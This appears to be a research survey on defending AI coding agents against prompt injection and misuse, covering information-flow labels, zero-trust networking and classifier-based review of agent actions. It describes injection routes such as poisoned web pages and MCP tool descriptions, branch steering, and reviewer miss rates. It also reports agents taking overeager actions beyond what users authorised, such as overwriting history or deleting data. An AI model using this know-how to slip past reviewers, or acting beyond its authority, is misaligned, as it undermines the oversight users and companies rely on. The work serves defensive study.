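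The refusal in step 8 is a drawback of the protection, because the rule that stopped the theft also stopped the assistant from finishing its work.

### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared FIDES with a simple agent that had no protection, and with the same agent plus labels and policy checks. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

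| | Simple agent | Simple agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without the policy check, FIDES let 21 injections through, because the planner could open a variable containing an injection and continue working. With the check, it let none through, but that result depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, so no attack could enter through a mislabelled field. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

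Better models recover some of the tasks lost to these restrictions. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1, a reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, which often confused variables or called tools unnecessarily. But a better model cannot remove the conflict between the restrictions and tasks whose next step depends on untrusted data. Such tasks make up about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack suite and 44% of its banking suite, where a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning strictly separate from data.

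Even with newer models, CaMeL's policies reduce the number of tasks it completes. Zhou and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, it completed 4 to 6 tasks with its policies on and 13 to 17 with them off. ELBA lets a sub-agent keep using tools after reading untrusted data, but lowers its privileges to match the source. It completed 8 to 10 tasks with policies and 14 to 18 without.

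Both systems also resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks with their policies off, so those attacks can no longer be used to test whether the policies help. The researchers instead simulated a complete takeover of ELBA by replacing a sub-agent's task with any injected text it received. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This result is better evidence that the policies limit what the agent can do than the ordinary benchmark score, because it does not depend on the model resisting the injection. Task completion under these attacks was lower with policies (40% to 48%) than without them (67% to 76%).

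Kolluri and colleagues argue against comparing a protected agent with an unrestricted one, because in practice a company would make the unrestricted agent ask a person before each consequential action. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, a simple agent that needs approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks, and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them.

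Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email with ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. In the coding example, the developer could endorse the upgrade notes before the planner opens them. But endorsing the notes makes the whole page trusted, including any hidden sentence the developer missed.

These results may still overstate how well the defences work. Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks state the full task in the user's request, which favours defences that shut out other information. They built AgentPI, a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds along the way. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. A coding assistant spends much of its time reading errors and deciding what to do next, so its work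 is probably closer to AgentPI's tasks than to those in most benchmarks.

### Imprecise labels

Labels also spread to data that they should not restrict. If an agent reads ten documents and uses one, the cautious rule gives its answer the restrictions of all ten. *Sightline* (2026) calls the excess "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs affected a tool call. In a replay of an agent under attack, a FIDES-style policy using these estimates blocked all 34 attack calls, but the estimates also dropped a few labels they should have kept. Part of the connection limit then depends on a judgement about text, as content review does.

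Labels can also miss some of the influence that untrusted data has. CaMeL's planner may write a plan with two branches, such as "if the notes mention a breaking change, open a ticket; otherwise, submit the code". A web page can determine which branch runs, although it cannot add a third. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering, and reports that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when that value depends on an untrusted condition.

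The confidentiality guarantee in FIDES has a related gap. It covers data that moves directly into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because the choice of actions can then leak data efficiently. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because a stricter rule would block almost every public action once the agent had read anything secret.

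### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A thief can use a stolen key from another computer, even after the agent's session has ended, to do anything the key permits. The company's tool permissions and egress filter don't apply on that computer.

Anthropic points out that keeping the key out of the sandbox prevents this kind of theft whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker. Claude Cowork's session token also has fewer rights than the user's own credentials, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's login.

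An attacker who controls the agent can still use the key indirectly, but only until the session ends. For example, an attacker might use the coding assistant's hidden key to damage the test server during one session, but couldn't use it to log in a month later.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tests a stricter design. Each credential works once, each approval covers only the exact content that the approver saw, and the system verifies the request again just before running it. An agent therefore cannot get approval for one command and run another. The design wrongly refused legitimate requests at a reported rate of 11.1%. Testing also exposed four implementation defects that design review had missed, which fits Anthropic's experience that custom security components are the least dependable.

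### Authorised but wrong

A permission system checks whether a rule allows an action, so it lets through harmful actions that the rules allow. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns a company's written policies into coded checks on tool calls, shows that this can happen even when enforcement works well. In AgentDojo's banking suite, 44% to 47% of attacks succeeded without these checks, depending on the model. With them, none of the malicious calls that the benchmark counts went through, but attackers still redirected payments to other payees the user already knew. In the office suite, some deletions ordered by attackers also ran. In one travel case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and no written rule prohibited this.

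Tighter rules would catch some of these cases. For example, a label system could enforce a rule that the payee must come from the user's own request. But if the user asks the agent to pay whoever sent the latest invoice, the payee has to come from the invoice.

Mistakes that involve no attacker are harder to rule out. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a payment suspicious because it was large, without reading the description, and changed the password. Every value it used was trusted, so the check passed. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that labels can replace human approval as a defence against injection, but not as a safeguard against the model misunderstanding its task.

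Such actions are also hard to find later. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

### Tools that change after approval

Many agents use tools that other organisations run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions, and the agent calls the tools through the server. The server may run on the user's own machine or on someone else's.

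Anthropic considers the difference between local and remote tools more important than it seems. A company can read a local tool's code and keep using the version it reviewed. The operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time, and the version the company approved is then no longer the one in use. The tool's name, arguments and web address may stay the same, so a rule that checks them would still allow the call.

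Attackers can also use tool descriptions, which the runtime puts into the model's context so that the model knows how to use the tools. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious MCP server can hide instructions there that make the agent leak data. FIDES and Prudentia would not necessarily stop this, because both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the hidden instructions would reach the planner with a trusted label.

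A runtime could save each tool's approved description and block the tool if the text changes. That would catch a hidden instruction added to the description, but not a change to the server's code that left the description the same. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises users to treat any others as untrusted and to try them first with fake data, though a trial shows only how the tool behaved at the time.

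The company has more lasting control over what it gives the tool. Suppose the coding assistant uses a remote bug tracker. The company can give the assistant a credential that works only for the tracker, and can restrict the arguments of each call to a bug's number and new status. If the tracker's operator later turns hostile, or an attacker takes over the server, they can misuse the bug records already stored there, but those calls will not give them the company's source code.

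## What does the record of network segmentation and zero trust show?

Egress filters and tool permissions limit what one agent can do from its own environment. A company also has to plan for those limits failing and an attacker, or the agent itself, getting onto a company machine. Network segmentation divides a network into zones, so that access to one zone does not give access to the others. Zero trust is a security design in which the company checks each request separately and does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. Both ideas are older than today's AI agents, and the US government has been moving its own systems to zero trust since 2021. Security tests and one large espionage case suggest that segmentation and zero trust can stop an attack from spreading, but there is little evidence on how often they do.

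### Segmentation and lateral movement

Attackers often break in wherever it is easiest, such as through an employee's laptop or a neglected web server, and then use that machine to reach others, which security specialists call lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies. Agencies had focused on guarding the edge of the network, and anyone who logged in once could use a broad range of resources inside.

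Segmentation puts barriers, such as firewalls, between groups of machines. If a company has 200 machines that can all connect to each other, an attacker who controls one can try to break into the other 199. If the company divides them into ten zones of 20 and blocks all traffic between zones, the attacker can try only the other 19 in the same zone.

Companies need some traffic between zones, and the permitted connections can form chains. Suppose the coding assistant's sandbox can reach a test server, the test server can reach a build server, and the build server can publish to the live product. No rule lets the sandbox contact the live product, but an attacker who takes over each machine in turn can still reach it. A compromised machine puts at risk every machine it can reach through a chain of permitted connections. One new connection can join two large zones. A shared server can also join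 them, because machines on both sides accept data from it.

### How zero trust checks a request

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of concepts for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner treats as already compromised. Their model has a policy decision point, which determines whether a requester may use a resource, and a policy enforcement point, which opens and closes the connection. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which applies the rules, and a policy administrator, which carries out the engine's decisions. For example, an employee in human resources might open the staff database:

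1. The employee's laptop sends a request, and the enforcement point intercepts it.
2. The policy engine checks the employee's identity, the condition of the laptop and whether the employee's role includes the database. It can also consider the time, the location and the account's usual behaviour.
3. If the engine approves, the policy administrator issues any credential needed for the session and has the enforcement point open the connection.
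4. The enforcement point monitors the connection and closes it if the engine withdraws its approval.

Rose and colleagues compare older networks to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. An enforcement point cannot control what happens behind it, so zero trust places one as close as possible to each resource. One way to do this is micro-segmentation, which puts a single resource or a small group behind its own gateway.

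The guide requires less than the phrase "per-request" suggests. Under its basic principles, an organisation grants access for a session and may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". Approval for one resource never extends to another, and the organisation should keep re-evaluating during the session, but it decides how often in its own policy. This matters more for agents than for people, because one agent session can include hundreds of tool calls.

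### From the Jericho Forum to the federal mandate

Rose and colleagues trace the idea of zero trust to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core", which focused on securing individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, a group that publicised the weaknesses of perimeter defences in 2004. John Kindervag later coined the term at the research firm Forrester.

Google built the best-known early example of zero trust, BeyondCorp, after hackers broke into its network in 2009. Employees reach internal applications over ordinary internet connections, and access depends on the user and the device. BeyondCorp shows that a very large company can work this way, but not how many attacks the design stops.

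A 2021 executive order made zero trust official US government policy. *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022) set federal agencies specific goals for identity, devices, networks, applications and data, to be met by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Young, who was acting head of the White House budget office, particularly emphasized identity. Staff had to use login methods that resist phishing, and agencies had to treat every application as if it were exposed to the internet.

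The goal for networks was more modest. Agencies had to encrypt web traffic and name lookups. They also had to "begin executing a plan" to split their networks into isolated environments, so an agency could meet the deadline with most of its segmentation still to do.

### SolarWinds as a test of outbound filtering

In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had put a backdoor into Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. Nearly 18,000 organisations were potentially exposed, but the hackers activated the backdoor in far fewer. CyberScoop counts at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims, and describes the campaign as suspected Russian espionage. Once inside, the hackers abused identity management systems to take email and other data from internal networks and Microsoft's cloud.

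Senator Ron Wyden asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency whether firewalls could have prevented the Orion compromise. In its reply, CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers "would have neutralized the malware". Some victims had such a firewall. It blocked the malware's connection attempts, and CISA saw no further exploitation on those networks.

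This evidence comes from a real attack and is some of the best available for outbound filtering, but it is limited. CISA did not state how many victims had the firewall, and the hackers ignored most of the exposed organisations, so some victims with the firewall might have avoided later damage even without it. The blocked connections are stronger evidence than the absence of later damage, because they show that the firewall cut off the route the hackers needed.

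CISA added that blocking outbound traffic does not work against every type of intrusion and may not be feasible for agencies whose operations need those connections. It also thought that imposing specific network settings on many agencies at once was impractical. For Orion, though, blocking would probably have disrupted little. According to Wyden, SolarWinds' chief executive had told the senator's office that Orion servers had no need to contact unknown servers on the internet. SC Magazine reported that security experts thought blocking outbound traffic alone would not have kept organisations from being infiltrated. Their view fits the facts, since the firewall would have left the malicious update installed.

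Inspecting traffic did much worse. The government's EINSTEIN system looked for known signs of attack at the edge of agency networks, and nobody yet knew the signs of this one. Commercial tools that looked for suspicious behaviour also missed it. CISA knew of no agency or company running a system for spotting unusual network behaviour that would have caught the intrusion. The firewall rule did not depend on knowledge of the attack, because it refused every connection. The comparison is only a rough guide to agents, since these tools examined network traffic rather than using a language model to judge an agent's plans.

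Wyden also asked what percentage of agencies had segmented their internal networks. CISA had recommended segmentation for years but had no data on which agencies had done it.

### Security tests

In early 2023, a red team from CISA attacked a large federal agency with the agency's permission but without warning its network defenders. The testers broke into the part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system and eventually controlled all of that part. They could not move from there into the Windows part because they had no credentials for it. They then tricked an employee with a phishing message, which gave them separate access to the Windows network. There they found unprotected administrator credentials, took over the whole Windows network and moved on to another organisation that the agency trusted. The defenders noticed none of this during the first phase of the exercise.

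The boundary between Solaris and Windows slowed the attack, but the testers failed to cross it because they lacked credentials, and CISA thought a patient attacker could probably have succeeded. Inside each half of the network, compromising one system led to the compromise of the others. CISA recommended strong segmentation and an allowlist approach to network behaviour. Its red team had found that lists of known threats mostly produced an unmanageable number of irrelevant alerts.

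*Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, covers a larger set of tests: 49 assessments in fiscal year 2022. The office concluded that even partial zero trust could help military commands keep working through an attack if well-trained people defended the network. In at least two commands, staff had secured the headquarters networks so well that red teams could not break in, or could not move around when given access. DOT&E reports elsewhere that red teams have difficulty disrupting missions where trained defenders work in environments that use zero trust concepts.

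These results come from actual attacks on working networks, so they are more informative than opinion. However, they cannot separate the effect of the design from that of good defenders, because the two appear together. The simulated attackers were also usually much weaker than a hostile state would be. In 2022, DOT&E had not yet seen zero trust completely implemented anywhere in the department, and segmentation remained a problem.

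Two later military systems scored at or near the maximum for zero trust. PEO Digital, a Navy technology office, reports that the Navy's Flank Speed cloud service, which has more than 560,000 users, met all 91 of the Pentagon's "target" activities for zero trust and 60 of its 61 "advanced" ones. AFCEA's *DISA's Zero-Trust Transformation Takes Major Step Forward* reports 152 out of 152 for Thunderdome, a system from the Pentagon's network agency. Both evaluations included attack testing, and Microsoft, whose cloud Flank Speed uses, took part in the Navy's. The scores count how many of the required activities each system delivers, so they don't show what percentage of attacks it stops.

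### Adoption figures and insurance claims

Official adoption figures vary with what the government counts. In September 2024, Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of ‘zero trust’ cyber upgrades* quoted the federal chief information officer, who put the 24 largest agencies "in the high 90 percent range" on the strategy's initial goals. Across all agencies, completion had risen from 81% to 87%. Officials in the article wanted to know how agencies were testing their new defences, and a former CISA official who then worked at a security vendor called for more rigorous red-team tests of civilian systems.

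Congress's audit office, GAO, found much less progress on a narrower measure. For *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), it surveyed 23 large civilian agencies about a programme that supplies them with monitoring tools. Officials from 21 agencies reported that they had not fully implemented the programme's network security and data protection capabilities. This finding is compatible with the earlier figure because the strategy's network goal was only for agencies to start separating their systems, while GAO asked about finished capabilities in one programme.

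The Defense Department set itself a deadline of the end of fiscal year 2027 to adopt zero trust. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) still listed that target for the department's unclassified and secret networks. GAO separately reviewed 24 of the department's business systems and found that four had no plan for meeting the deadline.

None of these tests and audits compares breaches at similar organisations with and without segmentation. Insurance claims come closer to that kind of evidence, because each claim involves a real loss. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies of security measures, some of which use claims. The most effective measure was reducing the attack surface (the systems and functions an attacker can reach), followed by installing security updates quickly. In one study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that locked down their systems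 were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. That supports removing unnecessary access in general, but it does not measure the effect of segmentation or zero trust. The review's authors have ties to the cyber insurer Coalition, whose data they use.

The review's evidence on identity checks, which zero trust depends on, is mixed. Microsoft found that requiring a second login factor reduced the risk of a compromised account by 99%. In Marsh's study of whole organisations, the same measure had the smallest effect on claims of the eleven examined, possibly because organisations apply it inconsistently. Organisations with a second factor were also less likely to pay ransoms (69% against 81%). A login check does not help anyone recover files, so these organisations were probably better run in general. A simple comparison of companies with and without zero trust could be misleading for the same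 reason.

Evidence on agents in zero-trust systems is weaker still. GovExec's *From Policy to Practice* promotes a survey of 275 federal technology and security leaders. Only 11% had fully integrated AI into their zero-trust design, and 13% enforced security policy consistently across agents, applications, devices and cloud services. These self-reported adoption figures do not show whether the controls work.

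### When the requester is genuine but manipulated

Much of this design suits agents. A company can give each agent its own identity, keep it in a small network zone and authorise its access to each resource separately. If the coding assistant's sandbox has no connection to the payroll system, the assistant can't reach that system even if it follows an injected instruction to do so.

Identity checks help less when an attacker manipulates an agent from inside a legitimate session. Rose and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness with people, because an attacker who has a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the staff database. They also foresaw a version of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker who can interact with a security agent might trick it into granting access or performing a task for them. They add that software agents may face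 weaker login checks than people, such as a single key where a person would need a second factor.

Suppose a web page has injected instructions into the coding assistant. The checks would work differently from those on a stranger with a stolen password:

| Check | Stranger with a stolen password | Manipulated coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Is the requester genuine? | Fails if login needs a second factor | Passes, because it is the company's own agent |
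| Is the device in good condition? | Can fail on an unknown computer | Passes, because the agent runs where it always does |
| May this account use the resource? | Passes for whatever the employee may use | Passes for whatever the assistant may use |
| Is the behaviour normal? | May reveal unusual times or requests | May miss the attack if the requests resemble ordinary work |

The third check still limits the damage, since neither attacker can get anything outside the account's permissions. The last check is the most likely to detect a manipulated agent, but it depends on judging behaviour. An agent's requests change from task to task, so a developer's new assignment may look as unusual as an attack.

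Network segmentation also doesn't separate data within a model's context. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents in their study put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, which they compare to an operating system that fails to isolate its programs. A company can put its databases in separate zones, but once an agent has read from two of them, text from one can influence what it does with the other. The designs that give untrusted text to a quarantined model come closest to segmenting the context.

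### A network checkpoint for each agent

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, try to make access control take context into account. They object that ordinary access control authenticates a requester and then applies fixed permissions, without considering why the requester wants the data or where it will go next. Such permissions can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved service, but not from sharing too much with an approved one.

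Their design places a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts everything an agent sends, beside each agent. A control plane in a trusted part of the company's network writes the policies and distributes them to the sidecars, and the agents cannot change it. A request goes through these steps:

1. The sidecar's gateway intercepts the request before anything happens. This covers tool calls, file access, stored memory and messages to other agents.
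2. A classifier considers the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource and the risk, and chooses how to evaluate the request.
3. If a clear rule applies, a deterministic engine uses it. Such rules include tool permissions, network policies and limits on the number of requests.
4. If the answer depends on context, a semantic engine collects the user's intent, the current task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions, and judges whether the request fits its purpose.
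5. The gateway allows the request, refuses it, removes part of it or asks a person, and records the decision.

The coding assistant's downloads from the approved package registry could go to the deterministic engine. Its public comments would go to the semantic engine, which could remove private code before a comment was sent.

The design borrows from earlier work on networks. Ethane, an office network, used a central controller to set rules that simple switches enforced. It followed the principle that a policy works only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. Other researchers proposed networks in which machines cannot communicate until they receive a capability that the network can verify. For each task, Tran and colleagues would give an agent a capability that specifies the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

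Tran and colleagues base their rules about purpose on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on the roles of the sender and recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Sharing medical details may be appropriate in a health app but not in a restaurant booking. Tran and colleagues want software to apply such norms each time data moves by checking the sender, recipient, task and data labels.

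The researchers criticise existing defences that have a model apply the norms, because a model's answers vary. Yet their own control plane distributes "approved models for semantic evaluation" to the sidecars. Wherever a model makes the decision, the sidecar is reviewing content and can make the same mistakes as any other reviewer. Its advantage is its position, which prevents an agent that has been fooled from skipping the review.

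Tran and colleagues report no evaluation. They describe no working version, attack it with nothing, and give no figures for delays or wrongly refused requests. Their case for the network as the right place to control agents therefore rests on argument and on the history of other networks. They present the architecture as a starting point for research and list several problems:

- An attacker could manipulate the context that the agent supplies, and so persuade the semantic engine to approve a harmful request.
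- The sidecar cannot control what an outside service does with data after receiving it.
- The design filters only what an agent sends. Filtering what it receives is harder, because a malicious sender can hide or falsify the information that the filter needs.
- Agents create sub-agents and use new tools as they work, so an administrator cannot write every rule in advance.
- Each agent declares its role and trust level when it starts, and both may change during a task. Checking them continually would slow the system down.

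A semantic engine would have had a similar problem in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because the harmful request matched the instructions the employee had pasted in.

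## How does content review work, and how often does it miss?

Connection limits don't stop harmful actions that their rules permit, so a company also needs some form of content review. Reviewers can err by letting harmful actions through or by blocking harmless ones. Anthropic has published both error rates for the automatic reviewer in Claude Code. It blocked about 0.4% of benign commands and missed about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases.

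### Where a reviewer can look

| Form of review | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Web pages, files and tool results | What the agent will do after reading them |
| Human approval | A command or plan shown to the user | Anything the user doesn't notice or understand |
| Action classifier | A tool call before it runs | The behaviour of code that the call starts |
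| DLP | Outgoing requests | Sensitive material in an unfamiliar form |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning | Anything the model leaves out of it |
| Check on the final answer | The finished text or code | Damage done along the way |

Claude Code's input filter scans web pages, files and command output before the model reads them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the filter finds a likely injection, it adds a warning to the agent's context but leaves the text in place, so the agent still reads the text and has to resist any malicious instructions in it. Anthropic recommends scanning results from trusted tools as rigorously as any other results, because a vetted GitHub connector can still load a project page where a stranger has planted malicious instructions.

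A filter can do badly on material unlike its training data. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending emails. The system blocked 18 of them when a classifier trained on prompt-injection text checked every type of action. The classifier caused 14 of those false alarms, each with a confidence score of 1.00. The system blocked none in its default configuration, which sends the error-prone types of action to a different evaluator.

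Checks on the final answer suit chatbots better than agents. Chu points out that a chatbot takes one input and produces one output, so filters on both cover everything it does. An agent can cause harm through a combination of actions that are each authorised, or through text planted in its memory weeks earlier. A final check is still useful when the work stays in draft until someone accepts it. A colleague can reject the coding assistant's changes to the payment module before customers use them, but can't tell from those changes that the assistant also deleted a test database.

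DLP scanners check outgoing requests for recognisable formats, such as card numbers or the opening line of a private key. They may miss a secret that an agent has encoded, and source code has no fixed format for them to match. Claude Code's reviewer now has rules with a similar purpose. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer distinguishes secrets from other confidential information and checks whether a code upload would go to a public, private or trusted repository. It might stop an upload to a stranger's GitHub repository, which a hostname filter would allow.

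### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The company calls this approval fatigue. By August the approval rate was 97%.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers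 caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In this experiment, routine human approval added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. The testers had none of their own code at risk, however, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own systems.

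Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention to one decision about a whole task than to dozens about individual commands, although the high rejection rate doesn't show that they reject the right plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

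### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes how auto mode and its classifier model handle each action:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project folder. The classifier never sees these actions.
2. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls.
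3. A fast first stage gives a one-word decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision.
5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the job number came from a database or the agent made it up. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things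 users had plainly asked for.

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms, at the price of more misses:

| | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a code submission, and the agent might do so by overwriting the project's history, a drastic step that the request doesn't clearly cover.

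### What the error rates add up to

Suppose the coding assistant proposes 1,000 commands during a long project, and five of them are risky. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would make these mistakes on average:

- Benign commands blocked: 995 × 0.004 ≈ 4
- Risky commands allowed: 5 × 0.17 = 0.85

It would also block about 4.15 of the risky commands, so roughly half of all its blocks would be false alarms.

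If the misses are independent, the chance that all five risky commands are caught is 0.83⁵, or about 39%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore about 61%:

1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵ ≈ 0.61

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The chance of at least one miss would then be between about 39% and 83%. The experiment with paid testers had an 11% miss rate, which would make that chance about 44%, but the commands in that experiment were more obviously dangerous.

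The misses may not be independent, either. If the classifier misreads a vague request once, it may allow every risky command that follows from it. Misses would then affect fewer projects but do more damage in each. Whether 0.85 missed commands per project is tolerable depends on what those commands can reach, since the same command could ruin a scratch folder or a production database.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could account for that increase, because if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 9.5%. These figures measure the model's own resistance to injection,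 and a separate reviewer may stop some of the attacks that succeed against the model.

Newer figures are lower. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% of the time with full access. The Claude result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks turned off. The attacks were also optimised against Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted them to the newer models might do better.

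Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository was public. The reviewer also improved on the part of the test set that was kept hidden from Anthropic.

### Unclear permission

An action can be harmless or harmful depending on who authorised it, and reviewers often struggle to tell which. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

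Part of the problem was that the classifier never saw many of the actions. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Anthropic allows this because developers can inspect and undo the edits later, but Machine Heart notes that an agent can achieve the same effect with an edit as with a dangerous command. The 81% does not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose deliberately ambiguous requests. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April.

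*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether reviewers can tell a permitted operation from the same operation done without permission. It has 40 scenarios, such as sharing records for research or for patient care, and a reviewer passes a scenario only if it judges all four cases correctly. One configuration passed 34 scenarios, a model asked directly passed 22, and another configuration passed none. The way a company sets up its reviewer can therefore greatly affect the reviewer's accuracy.

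Anthropic's phishing exercise exposed the weakness of reviewers that rely on the user's intent. *Ajar* (2026) found the same weakness in auto mode, which allowed every tool call tested when the instruction for it was in the user's message. Anthropic has since added a "hard deny" category, which includes sending code or secrets outside the company. The classifier is supposed to block these actions even if the user asks for them, so a user who still wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

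### Harm hidden in the code

The text of a shell command may show very little about what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever instructions a project's build file lists under "clean". The command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

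Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without a reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% when Anthropic's auto mode was the reviewer. On a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, the rates were 19.7% without a reviewer and 14.8% with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results test Anthropic's design more than the version its customers use.

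Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to approve it. It takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command with the network disabled, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this report with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

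The researchers also varied what the approving model received:

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

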